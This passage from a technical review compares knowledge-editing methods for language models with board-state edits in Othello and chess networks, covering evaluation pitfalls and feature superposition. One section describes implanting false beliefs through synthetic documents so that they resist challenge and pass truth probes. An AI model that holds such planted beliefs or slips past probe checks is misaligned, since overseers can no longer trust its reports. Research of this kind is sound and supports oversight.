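| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

PropMEND slightly outperformed the prompt when both the entities and the relations were familiar, which shows that a weight edit made from one short text can spread. Training on questions about consequences was essential. When Liu, Durrett and Choi trained a version that edits fewer layers on paraphrases instead, its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

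The hypernetwork seems to have learned to spread facts mainly along connections like those in its training data. The scaled-up version used 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000, and its hypernetwork was more than twice the size of the model it edited. This version was almost perfect on familiar material but no better than the original when both the entities and the relations were new. The small transformer of Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a similar limit with the second step of a chain.

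### Forty thousand documents about one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues described in 2025, comes closest to the way a model learns facts in ordinary training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They started with several paragraphs describing a world where a false fact is true, such as one where people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

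A language model then planned and wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each generated document with a tag. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 prompts that tried to persuade the model of the fact. Across 24 false facts, they tested three things:

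- **Generality.** The model had to do tasks that depend on the fact only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The documents and the prompt usually led it to use the false fact, but AlphaEdit mostly failed.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Facts from the documents mostly survived, while facts from the prompt often did not.
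- **Internal representation.** The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. After training on the documents or with the prompt in place, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false.

This comparison was unusually hard for AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each long description into separate one-sentence edits. Together, those edits didn't produce a coherent change, but AlphaEdit might have done better with a single simple fact.

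In Gao and colleagues' self-distillation experiment, written reasoning often brought the old fact back. Slocum and colleagues found no consistent loss of the new fact when a Qwen3 model of the same size thought for longer before answering. The two studies used different facts, but training on thousands of documents may protect a new fact better than training on a short story and a few dozen answers.

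Facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The researchers also put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested it with stricter probes, trained specifically to separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. The probes detected most of the false facts, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up on the generated documents' wording, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

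### Costs and damage

The table compares what each method needs for a new fact and how it affects other knowledge. The measures of damage come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. The results for synthetic documents come from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), which repeated the method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with 10,000 documents per fact.

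| Method | Material for each fact | Effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| CaKE | Practice questions from another model | 25–39% of known facts about other subjects with the same relation survived, against 26–42% for fine-tuning |
| Self-distillation | One story and 30–60 questions | 83.3% on neighbouring facts, against 96.5% before |
| PropMEND | One short text, after 4,000 training examples | 83–94% on related single facts, against 87–91% before |
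| Synthetic documents | 10,000–40,000 documents and a separate training run | No clear change on three general tests, but worse at telling real things from invented ones |

Once its hypernetwork is trained, PropMEND is the fastest to use, taking about two seconds per edit, compared with about 21 for MEMIT on the same model. But its developers tested only one edit at a time, and in early trials it made longer answers worse. Self-distillation changed many facts in one training run and still worked well with half as many questions.

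The last entry in the table would be easy to miss with ordinary benchmarks. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and substances were real or fictional. After training on documents about a single false fact, the models were worse at telling real things from famous fictional ones and from names the researchers had made up.

Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, to avoid a training run for every fact. The model learned to treat new facts in the prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers that used an unfamiliar fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. When challenged, the model abandoned these facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact.

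### Whether a model can absorb a changed fact

These results show that language models can absorb a changed fact coherently. After training on synthetic documents, a model can use a false fact in code and estimates and defend it in an argument. This training works by changing the weights, so editing weights can't in itself be what stops a new fact from spreading.

A single statement is sometimes enough to make a new fact spread. PropMEND edited the model with one short text, and LEGIBLE used only a statement and its paraphrases. But standard updates on such a statement, whether by fine-tuning or by a locate-and-edit method, usually fail to spread the fact.

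It is less clear that the models work out the consequences themselves. The generated documents describe a world in which the new fact is true, including some of its implications, and the practice questions may cover the same consequences as the test. Slocum and colleagues did find effects far from the original fact. For example, a model taught a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. However, they scored only whether an answer fitted the false world better than the real one, which is an easier test than requiring the exact answer to a question that depends on a chain of facts.

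PropMEND's test with new entities and new relations is stricter, because the hypernetwork was not trained to handle those particular consequences. Accuracy was 17.7% after the weight edit, compared with 51.9% when the same model had the text in its prompt. The model could therefore often draw the inference from the text, but rarely after the edit. An Othello edit doesn't require training for each consequence, because the network has already learned to compute legal moves from almost any board.

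## Scoring board edits and fact edits by the same standard

PropMEND's 17.7% can't be compared directly with the roughly 0.1 errors per board that an Othello edit leaves, because the two numbers measure different things. Researchers score a board edit on the next move, and most of the right moves were already legal before the edit. They score a fact edit on questions that the model might have failed even without the edit.

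A fair comparison needs three numbers from each experiment: the null baseline, the score after the edit, and a ceiling. The ceiling is how well the unedited model does when nothing has changed, on the real board or with its original facts. The share of the distance that an edit covers is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{edited} - \text{null}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{null}}$$

An edit scores 0% if it has no effect and 100% if the model handles the new state as well as it handled the old one.

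### What 0.12 errors per board means

Li and colleagues compare the network's $N$ top-ranked moves with the $N$ legal ones, so the predicted set $P$ and the legal set $L$ have the same size. This gives

$$|P \setminus L| = |P| - |P \cap L| = |L| - |P \cap L| = |L \setminus P|$$

Every illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, and the score counts both as errors, so the number of errors on a board is always even. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means an average of 0.06 illegal moves, and at most 6% of the boards had any mistake. For boards that legal play can't reach, the limit is 3%.

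An edit changes the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares on average, presumably counting both the moves it adds and those it removes. An unedited network that predicts the real board's legal moves correctly can't get more moves wrong than the edit changed. If the score counted each wrong move once, the null baseline could be at most about 2.12. It is 2.68, so the score must count wrong moves twice.

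The null baseline also shows how much of a good score is due to the edit. Suppose the edited board has ten legal moves. At 1.34 wrong moves per board, the unedited network would already get about 87% of them right, because most legal moves stay legal when one disc changes. The edited network would get 99.4% right. Most of that score would be there without the edit, but the edit still removes 96% of the unedited network's errors.

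This calculation assumes that the best possible score is zero errors. Li and colleagues don't report the unedited network's score on real boards by this measure. If that network also makes a few errors, the true share is slightly higher than 96%.

The Othello score is therefore not easy to achieve, at least for a single turn. The edited network got the whole list of legal moves right on at least 94% of the reachable boards, whereas a question about a fact usually needs only one right answer.

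### Language-model tests for a game

Fact edits also face tests that board edits mostly haven't. Each has a natural counterpart in a game.

**Rewording.** In chess, the openings "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and "1.Nf3 e5 2.e4" lead to the same board. A paraphrase test would make the same edit after both and require the same moves. Vafa and colleagues compared games that reach the same board, but only in the unedited Othello network, which scored 0.98. Nanda and colleagues come closer because their fixed vector for a square works in many different games, but they didn't pair games that end on the same board. The test would be easier for a board edit than for ROME, because a board edit needs no trigger.

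**Locality** means that an edit leaves the other 63 squares unchanged. The Othello score tests this only indirectly, because accidentally flipping another disc worsens the score only if that disc affects which moves are legal. The blurred pawns in chess come from a single position in Karvonen's study. Running the probe on every square after each edit would show whether any others had changed.

**Chained consequences.** An edited disc should also flip if a move traps it two or three turns later. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues and Karvonen scored only the next turn. (Karvonen's five sampled moves are alternatives for that turn.)

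The closest result is the edit to the "flipped" feature, which covers 71% of the distance and leaves a mistake on up to 24% of boards. The strength of the edit may partly explain this, but the result suggests that an extra step of inference can weaken an edit in a game network too.

**Persistence.** A fact edit has to hold for every later prompt, whereas these board edits end with the run.

These three studies tested edited boards only for locality, and only partially. The Othello scores are strong evidence about the next move, but they don't show that a board edit would pass the tests that fact edits fail.

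### What the unedited model could already do

The game standard raises language models' scores most where the ceiling is low. Unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of the MQuAKE questions, so ROME's 7.4% covers at most 18% of the distance to that ceiling. The share would be lower if the unedited model sometimes gave the new answer by chance.

The experiments with PMET include all three numbers. The edit covered 19% of the distance from the null baseline to the ceiling when the edited fact came first, but the score fell slightly below the baseline when the edited fact came last. A low ceiling doesn't explain that drop, because the model had answered 44.3% of those questions correctly with its original facts.

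Leaving out the null baseline, the model's score before any edit, can make an edit look more effective than it is. Llama 3 answered 8% of questions about invented people correctly before any edit. Without subtracting those answers, Shi concludes that LEGIBLE recovers about three quarters of what the model can do and fine-tuning a quarter. Subtracting them lowers the shares to 69% and 15%.

An edit can score higher than the model's own unedited performance. Qwen2.5, for example, chained facts inserted with LEGIBLE more often than its original ones. Chess leaves almost no room for this, because the unedited network already makes legal moves 99.9% of the time. A share of 100% in a language model therefore means only that the model uses the new fact as well as an old one, and it may not use old ones very well.

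The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of editing methods. On the usual mix of two-hop questions, fine-tuning scored 71% in Qwen2.5 and AlphaEdit 19%. Without the questions that a model can answer by repeating the new object, AlphaEdit scored 53% and fine-tuning 30%.

The ceiling must also be measured with the same scoring rule as the edited score. Shi's strict rule halves the score for fine-tuning in Qwen2.5, but it also lowers the unedited model's score by about a third, so much of the drop comes from the rule.

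### Tests that supply part of the answer

Other scoring practices make fact edits look better than they are. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at every step. If $q$ is the question and $y^*$ the right answer, the model's choice for word $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid q,\, y^*_{<j})$$

In real use, the model has only its own earlier words $\hat{y}_{<j}$ to continue from, so one mistake can lead to another.

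Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the model would begin with "Illinois". The test scores that word as wrong, then gives the model "Massachusetts" and has it predict the next word. "Institute of Technology" is then easy to predict, so the model gets most of the credit for an answer it wouldn't have given.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how large this effect can be in an unedited Llama 3. Llama's freely generated answers matched the benchmark's on only about 33% of 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common editing benchmark, as judged by another language model. With teacher forcing, Llama predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly across all 2,000 questions, and 37.6% on the questions where its own answer disagreed with the benchmark's. The score therefore hardly distinguishes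 facts the model can recall from facts it can't, and its null baseline is far above zero.

These questions are supposed to check locality, but a model that answers one wrongly after an edit may have answered it wrongly before the edit too. Liu and colleagues also criticise CounterFact for comparing only the old and new objects. A model passes if it gives Paris a higher probability than Rome as the location of the Louvre, even if the edit has left Paris with a low probability. They propose comparing the model's whole next-word distribution before and after the edit, which would detect smaller changes and wouldn't need a list of right answers.

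The most thorough study of the edited fact itself is *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tested editors by having them correct models' wrong answers to questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Success was about 96% under the usual editing tests, but when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had to answer in its own words, success averaged 38.5% across six editors.

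That average understates how well the better methods work, because it includes 1.2% for GRACE and 21.6% for WISE, which store edits in added modules. ROME scored 58.5%, and on CounterFact it still got 84 to 88% in three models under the realistic test.

Yang and colleagues then changed the procedure one part at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and shows the success rate on the edited questions, as a percentage.

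| Test procedure | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Prompt includes a task instruction | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points here, but letting the model generate until it stops on its own lowers it by almost 23. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model generates after that. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Yang and colleagues count repetition as an error, although a model that repeats the right name has arguably learned the fact and just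 failed to stop.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) already treats free generation as a core measure because teacher forcing overestimates what edited models can do.

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits one after another. Under the realistic test, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three models, while fine-tuning's stayed between 23% and 53%. The board edits were never tested like this.

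Inflated scores for direct recall make fact editing look closer to board editing than it is. They also make the contrast between recall and consequences within language models look sharper, because some edits that seem to fail only on the consequences may never have produced a usable fact.

### Help for the board edits

The Othello test also supplies part of the answer. It takes exactly $N$ moves from the network, where $N$ is the number of legal moves, just as the fact-editing tests supply the length of the right answer. The edits of Lee and colleagues did well without this help, but their strength was chosen separately for each sample, which is another kind of help.

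Li et al. and Karvonen report results from the best layers and strengths they tried. Shi fixed the design of LEGIBLE on separate questions before testing it, so its results are less likely to benefit from a lucky choice. This wouldn't make a 96% share a failure, but it means the scoring bias doesn't always favour the same side.

### The cases on one scale

The table compares the main results. The Othello rows give errors per board, so lower is better there, and the other rows give percentages of right answers or legal outputs. A dash marks a missing number.

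Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between board edits and fact edits, but not all of it. Measured against what the models could do without an edit, activation edits cover 50 to 89% of the distance in language models and 71 to 96% in games, so the ranges overlap. AlphaEdit's 53% is close to its ceiling when the edited fact comes first in a chain. But even with better scoring, PMET still falls short when the edited fact comes at the end of a chain, as does PropMEND with unfamiliar entities and relations.

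| Edit | Null baseline | Edited | Ceiling | Share covered | Why the row isn't fully comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activation edits in games** | | | | | |
| Othello, flip a disc | 2.68 | 0.12 | 0 | 96% | Ceiling assumed |
| Othello, subtract "flipped" | 1.686 | 0.486 | 0 | 71% | Ceiling assumed |
| Chess, delete a piece, 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 87% | Only the piece about to move |
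| Chess, delete a piece, 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 99.8 | 84% | Only the piece about to move |
| **Activation edits in language models** | | | | | |
| T5, empty a beaker | 37.9 | 75.4 | 81 | 87% | Ceiling calculated from two other scores |
| BART, empty a beaker | 20.4 | 57.7 | 84 | 59% | Ceiling calculated from two other scores |
| Qwen2.5, insert the bridge entity | 6 | 20 | 34 | 50% | Inserts the true entity, at the best layer |
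| Llama 3, insert the bridge entity | 3 | 26 | 33 | 77% | Inserts the true entity, at the best layer |
| Qwen3, insert the bridge entity | 4 | 20 | 22 | 89% | Inserts the true entity, at the best layer |
| **Weight edits in language models** | | | | | |
| GPT-J, ROME, chains of two to four facts | – | 7.4 | 40.5 | At most 18% | No null baseline |
| GPT-J, PMET, edited fact first | 6.0 | 12.1 | 38.4 | 19% | Some chains have several edits |
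| GPT-J, PMET, edited fact last | 7.0 | 6.5 | 44.3 | None | Some chains have several edits |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit, edited fact first | – | 53 | 54 | At most 98% | No null baseline |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit, edited fact second | – | 9 | – | Unknown | No null baseline or ceiling |
| Qwen2.5, PropMEND, new entities and relations | 9.1 | 17.7 | 51.9 | 20% | Ceiling has the new text in the prompt |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning on invented people | 8 | 17 | 67 | 15% | Ceiling names the bridge entity |
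| Llama 3, LEGIBLE on invented people | 8 | 49 | 67 | 69% | Ceiling names the bridge entity |

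## How many features share the space being edited

Many fact edits score lower than board edits even when researchers use the same scale for both. One reason may be that a language model packs many more features into its vectors than an Othello network does, so changing one feature disturbs more of the others.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network's vectors have only two numbers, but it needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can't give all three perpendicular directions, but it can space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

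$$w_A = (1,\, 0), \qquad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction. If only B is present, the vector is $w_B$, which gives −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. A nonlinear step then sets the negative values to zero, leaving only B, so the overlap causes no error.

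Now a researcher adds $w_A$ to switch on A as well. The value for A rises only to 0.5, half the intended value. The edit also lowers the value for B from 1 to 0.5 and the value for C to −1.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

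Rare features can share space because they seldom appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the expected interference therefore depends on both how much the features' directions overlap and how often the other features are active. Longer vectors also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

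### Counting the squares

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the linear probe for Othello-GPT has three outputs for each of the 64 squares, which makes 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Karvonen's chess models also have 512 dimensions, but their probes have 832 directions because each square has 13 possible states. The chess board, unlike the Othello board, apparently could not fit without overlap.

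These counts are too high because the directions aren't independent. A square that is neither mine nor yours must be empty, so two directions per square are enough in Othello and twelve in chess, for totals of 128 and 768. Pawns can never stand on the first or last rank, which removes another 32 from the chess total, but 736 is still more than 512.

Chess piece features can also share space with little interference because few are active at once. A position has at most 32 pieces, so no more than about 4% of the 768 piece features are active. On a full Othello board, half of the 128 disc features are active.

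This alone probably doesn't explain why the other pawns became less distinct when Karvonen deleted one. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, positive or negative. If the chess model had spread its features as far apart as it could, deleting one pawn would change each of the others by a few per cent, which would hardly show on a heat map.

The pawn directions therefore probably overlap for a more specific reason. They may share a component for "pawn", much as Lee and colleagues found shared parts in Othello's directions. The overlap could also come from the probe. Several pawns are often still on their starting squares together, so a probe could learn to treat one as evidence for another, and subtracting the probe's direction would then remove a little of each pawn. Comparing pawns with knights would help to show whether the cause is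 specific to pawns, because general crowding should blur both about equally.

### Searching for features without labels

A probe finds only the features that researchers ask about. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of features by splitting each activation vector $x$ into a sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature for the input $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises active features, so most strengths are zero for any one input.

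*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* used board games to test whether SAEs find the right features. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each property, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged the scores. For reconstruction, they combined all the features that indicate some property with at least 95% precision and measured how well these recover the whole board. The table gives the best scores, where 1 is perfect.

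| | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board, but usually not as one feature per square. Some features stood for larger patterns, including one that was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. The chess network therefore represents more than the position of each piece, so 832 isn't a count of its features. 8,192 isn't a count of them either, because the researchers chose that number.

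The results also depend on the type of SAE. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried eight types on Othello-GPT to see whether they helped detect illegal moves. The best raised the detection score from about 0.68 to 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5, but only some of the eight beat the ordinary activations.

The number of features active at once may matter more than the number that exist. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a newer type of SAE matched the others on the chess model with up to 150 active features but did worse with more. The researchers suggest that this is because 150 is already a large share of the chess model's 512 dimensions. Even the largest number of active features they used for the language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was a much smaller share of its dimensions. A language model stores far more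 knowledge than a chess model, but its activations are not necessarily more crowded at any one moment.

### Facts per parameter

A language model's weights have to hold everything the model knows, including what it isn't using at the moment. *Physics of Language Models* puts their capacity at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reviews this figure and a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

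The number of facts a model can store depends on how much information each one contains. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 1.6 to 2.8 billion such facts, or one for every 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. An invented biography in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contains about 47.6 bits, so the same model could store about 290 million of those at 2 bits per parameter.

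Direct counts are lower. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 160 million parameters memorised 7 million facts with 80% accuracy, or one fact for every 23 parameters. Part of the difference is that each answer had to be picked from 6 million entities, which takes about 22 bits.

This limit still seems to hold for newer models. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size. Li compared 100 open models and found that recall of obscure facts was not measurably better in later models than in earlier ones of the same size.

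These figures don't directly measure how much else an edit will disturb. ROME changes one matrix, and the side effects depend on the keys that identify subjects there. In GPT-J a key has 16,384 numbers, so at most 16,384 subjects could have mutually perpendicular keys in any one layer. The model's training text very probably mentions many more subjects than that.

### How an edit reaches another subject

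By ROME's update formula, an edit to a subject with key $k_*$ also passes on a share of its change to any other subject, with key $k$. The share depends on the key covariance $C$, and only the top of the fraction varies from one subject to another:

$$p(k_*, k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) rewrite this as an ordinary dot product between rescaled keys. They multiply every key by $C^{-1/2}$, which shrinks the directions that text uses heavily. The share is zero when the rescaled keys are perpendicular.

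Suppose each key has two numbers, $C$ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the Eiffel Tower's key is $(4, 1)$. Rescaling divides the first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the tower's key becomes $(1, 1)$. The table shows what happens to three other subjects.

| Key | Cosine similarity to the tower's key | Rescaled key | Share of the edit received |
|---|---|---|---|
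| $(4, 0.5)$ | 0.99 | $(1, 0.5)$ | 75% |
| $(4, -1)$ | 0.88 | $(1, -1)$ | 0% |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.24 | $(0, 1)$ | 50% |

The edit most affects subjects whose keys are similar to the tower's after rescaling. Before rescaling, the second subject's key is much like the tower's, but the edit does not affect that subject. The third subject receives half of the change, even though its key is quite different from the tower's before rescaling.

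### Measuring the overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues calculated these shares for 128 facts from CounterFact in 11 language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each layer, they took each fact's key at the last token of the subject and compared it with every other key. Every layer of every model had some overlapping keys, although most shares were close to zero.

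Hu and colleagues compared models using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie very far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and they conclude that larger models store facts with less overlap.

But a few very large overlaps also raise kurtosis, so kurtosis alone can't establish the conclusion. The lists of the 20 largest shares in each model's first layer provide clearer evidence. A pair of facts can appear twice in a list because the share depends on which fact a researcher edits.

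| Model, from smallest to largest | Shares of 0.95 or more | 20th largest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 6 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 9 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 0.07 |

As the models get larger, moderate overlaps shrink, which supports Hu and colleagues, but the number of almost complete overlaps grows. In GPT-J, the overlap is 1.00 between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model applies the same operation to such pairs because the facts are closely related.

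A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair probably share their last token, since they end in the same characters. GPT-J runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so its first MLP block receives only that token, and two subjects with the same last token must have the same key there. This shared key has little to do with a shortage of space. It also matters little for ordinary edits, because methods such as MEMIT edit GPT-J in later layers, after attention has brought in information from the rest of the name.

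### From overlap to collapse

After $n$ edits, the total change in the output for an unedited key $k_j$ is a sum:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of the $i$-th edited subject and $\delta_i$ is the change that the edit makes to that subject's output. If every share were zero, a researcher could make any number of edits without disturbing other subjects. Hu and colleagues argue that, because real keys overlap, the interference builds up linearly until the model fails. To show this, they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, whose confidence in unrelated facts fell until those facts were lost.

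The formula shows how repeated edits can cause damage, but the damage doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of edits. The shares average about zero, so positive and negative ones partly cancel. If the edits acted like random pushes, 10,000 of them would disturb a fact about 100 times as much as one edit. The damage would grow faster if many edits pushed in the same direction.

The experiment also doesn't establish the paper's claim that overlap is "the fundamental reason" for the collapse. Hu and colleagues tested repeated editing only in GPT-J, so they don't show that models with less overlap survive more edits. They could also have checked whether the model first forgot the facts with the largest predicted disturbance.

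### Damage and failed propagation

Overlap can explain why an edit damages unrelated facts. It doesn't by itself explain why a related fact fails to update.

After an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a question about the tower's country still contains the tower's name. The key is therefore almost the same as in the edited prompt, and the MLP block supplies nearly all of the new value. If the model still answers "France", the problem must arise in later layers, when they use that value or retrieve a separately stored country.

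Less overlap also wouldn't help with questions that only describe the tower, since the early layers may never compute its key. If the keys were perpendicular, an edit would change only the output for the edited key, and every consequence would depend on later layers using that output.

The two problems also occur separately. In the transformer that Hase and colleagues trained on Wikidata entities, edits barely affected other subjects, but only 1% of the dependent facts changed as they should. More space didn't help Karmim and colleagues' unedited models chain facts either, since the largest was no better at two-hop questions than the smallest.

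Crowding could still hinder propagation indirectly. If the vector for a bridge entity overlaps with many others, the interference may cause later layers to retrieve the wrong second fact. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to failed propagation.

### Changing only the size

Comparing GPT-2 with Llama can't isolate the effect of crowding, because the two differ in training text and design as well as size. A better test would be to train transformers with the same number of layers but different widths on facts about one invented world. Before any edit, each would need to have memorised the facts equally well and answer the same share of two-hop questions. Otherwise a wider model might do better after an edit because it had learned more.

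The researcher would then make the same edits in every model, measure the overlap between keys, and score unrelated facts separately from dependent facts, which should change with the edit. If crowding causes the damage, wider models should preserve more unrelated facts, and those whose keys overlap most with the edited fact's key should be damaged most. If crowding also keeps edits from reaching dependent facts, more of those facts should change in wider models.

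A second version would keep the width fixed and vary the number of invented subjects, with the same amount of training on each fact. This would change how many features share the space without changing the network's design.

A researcher could run the same test on Othello by training copies of Othello-GPT with 512, 256, 128 and 64 dimensions, keeping those that still predict legal moves almost perfectly, and flipping the same discs in each. At 64 dimensions, even the 128 independent disc features would have to overlap. If the edits still worked at that size, crowding would be a much less likely explanation for the failures in language models.
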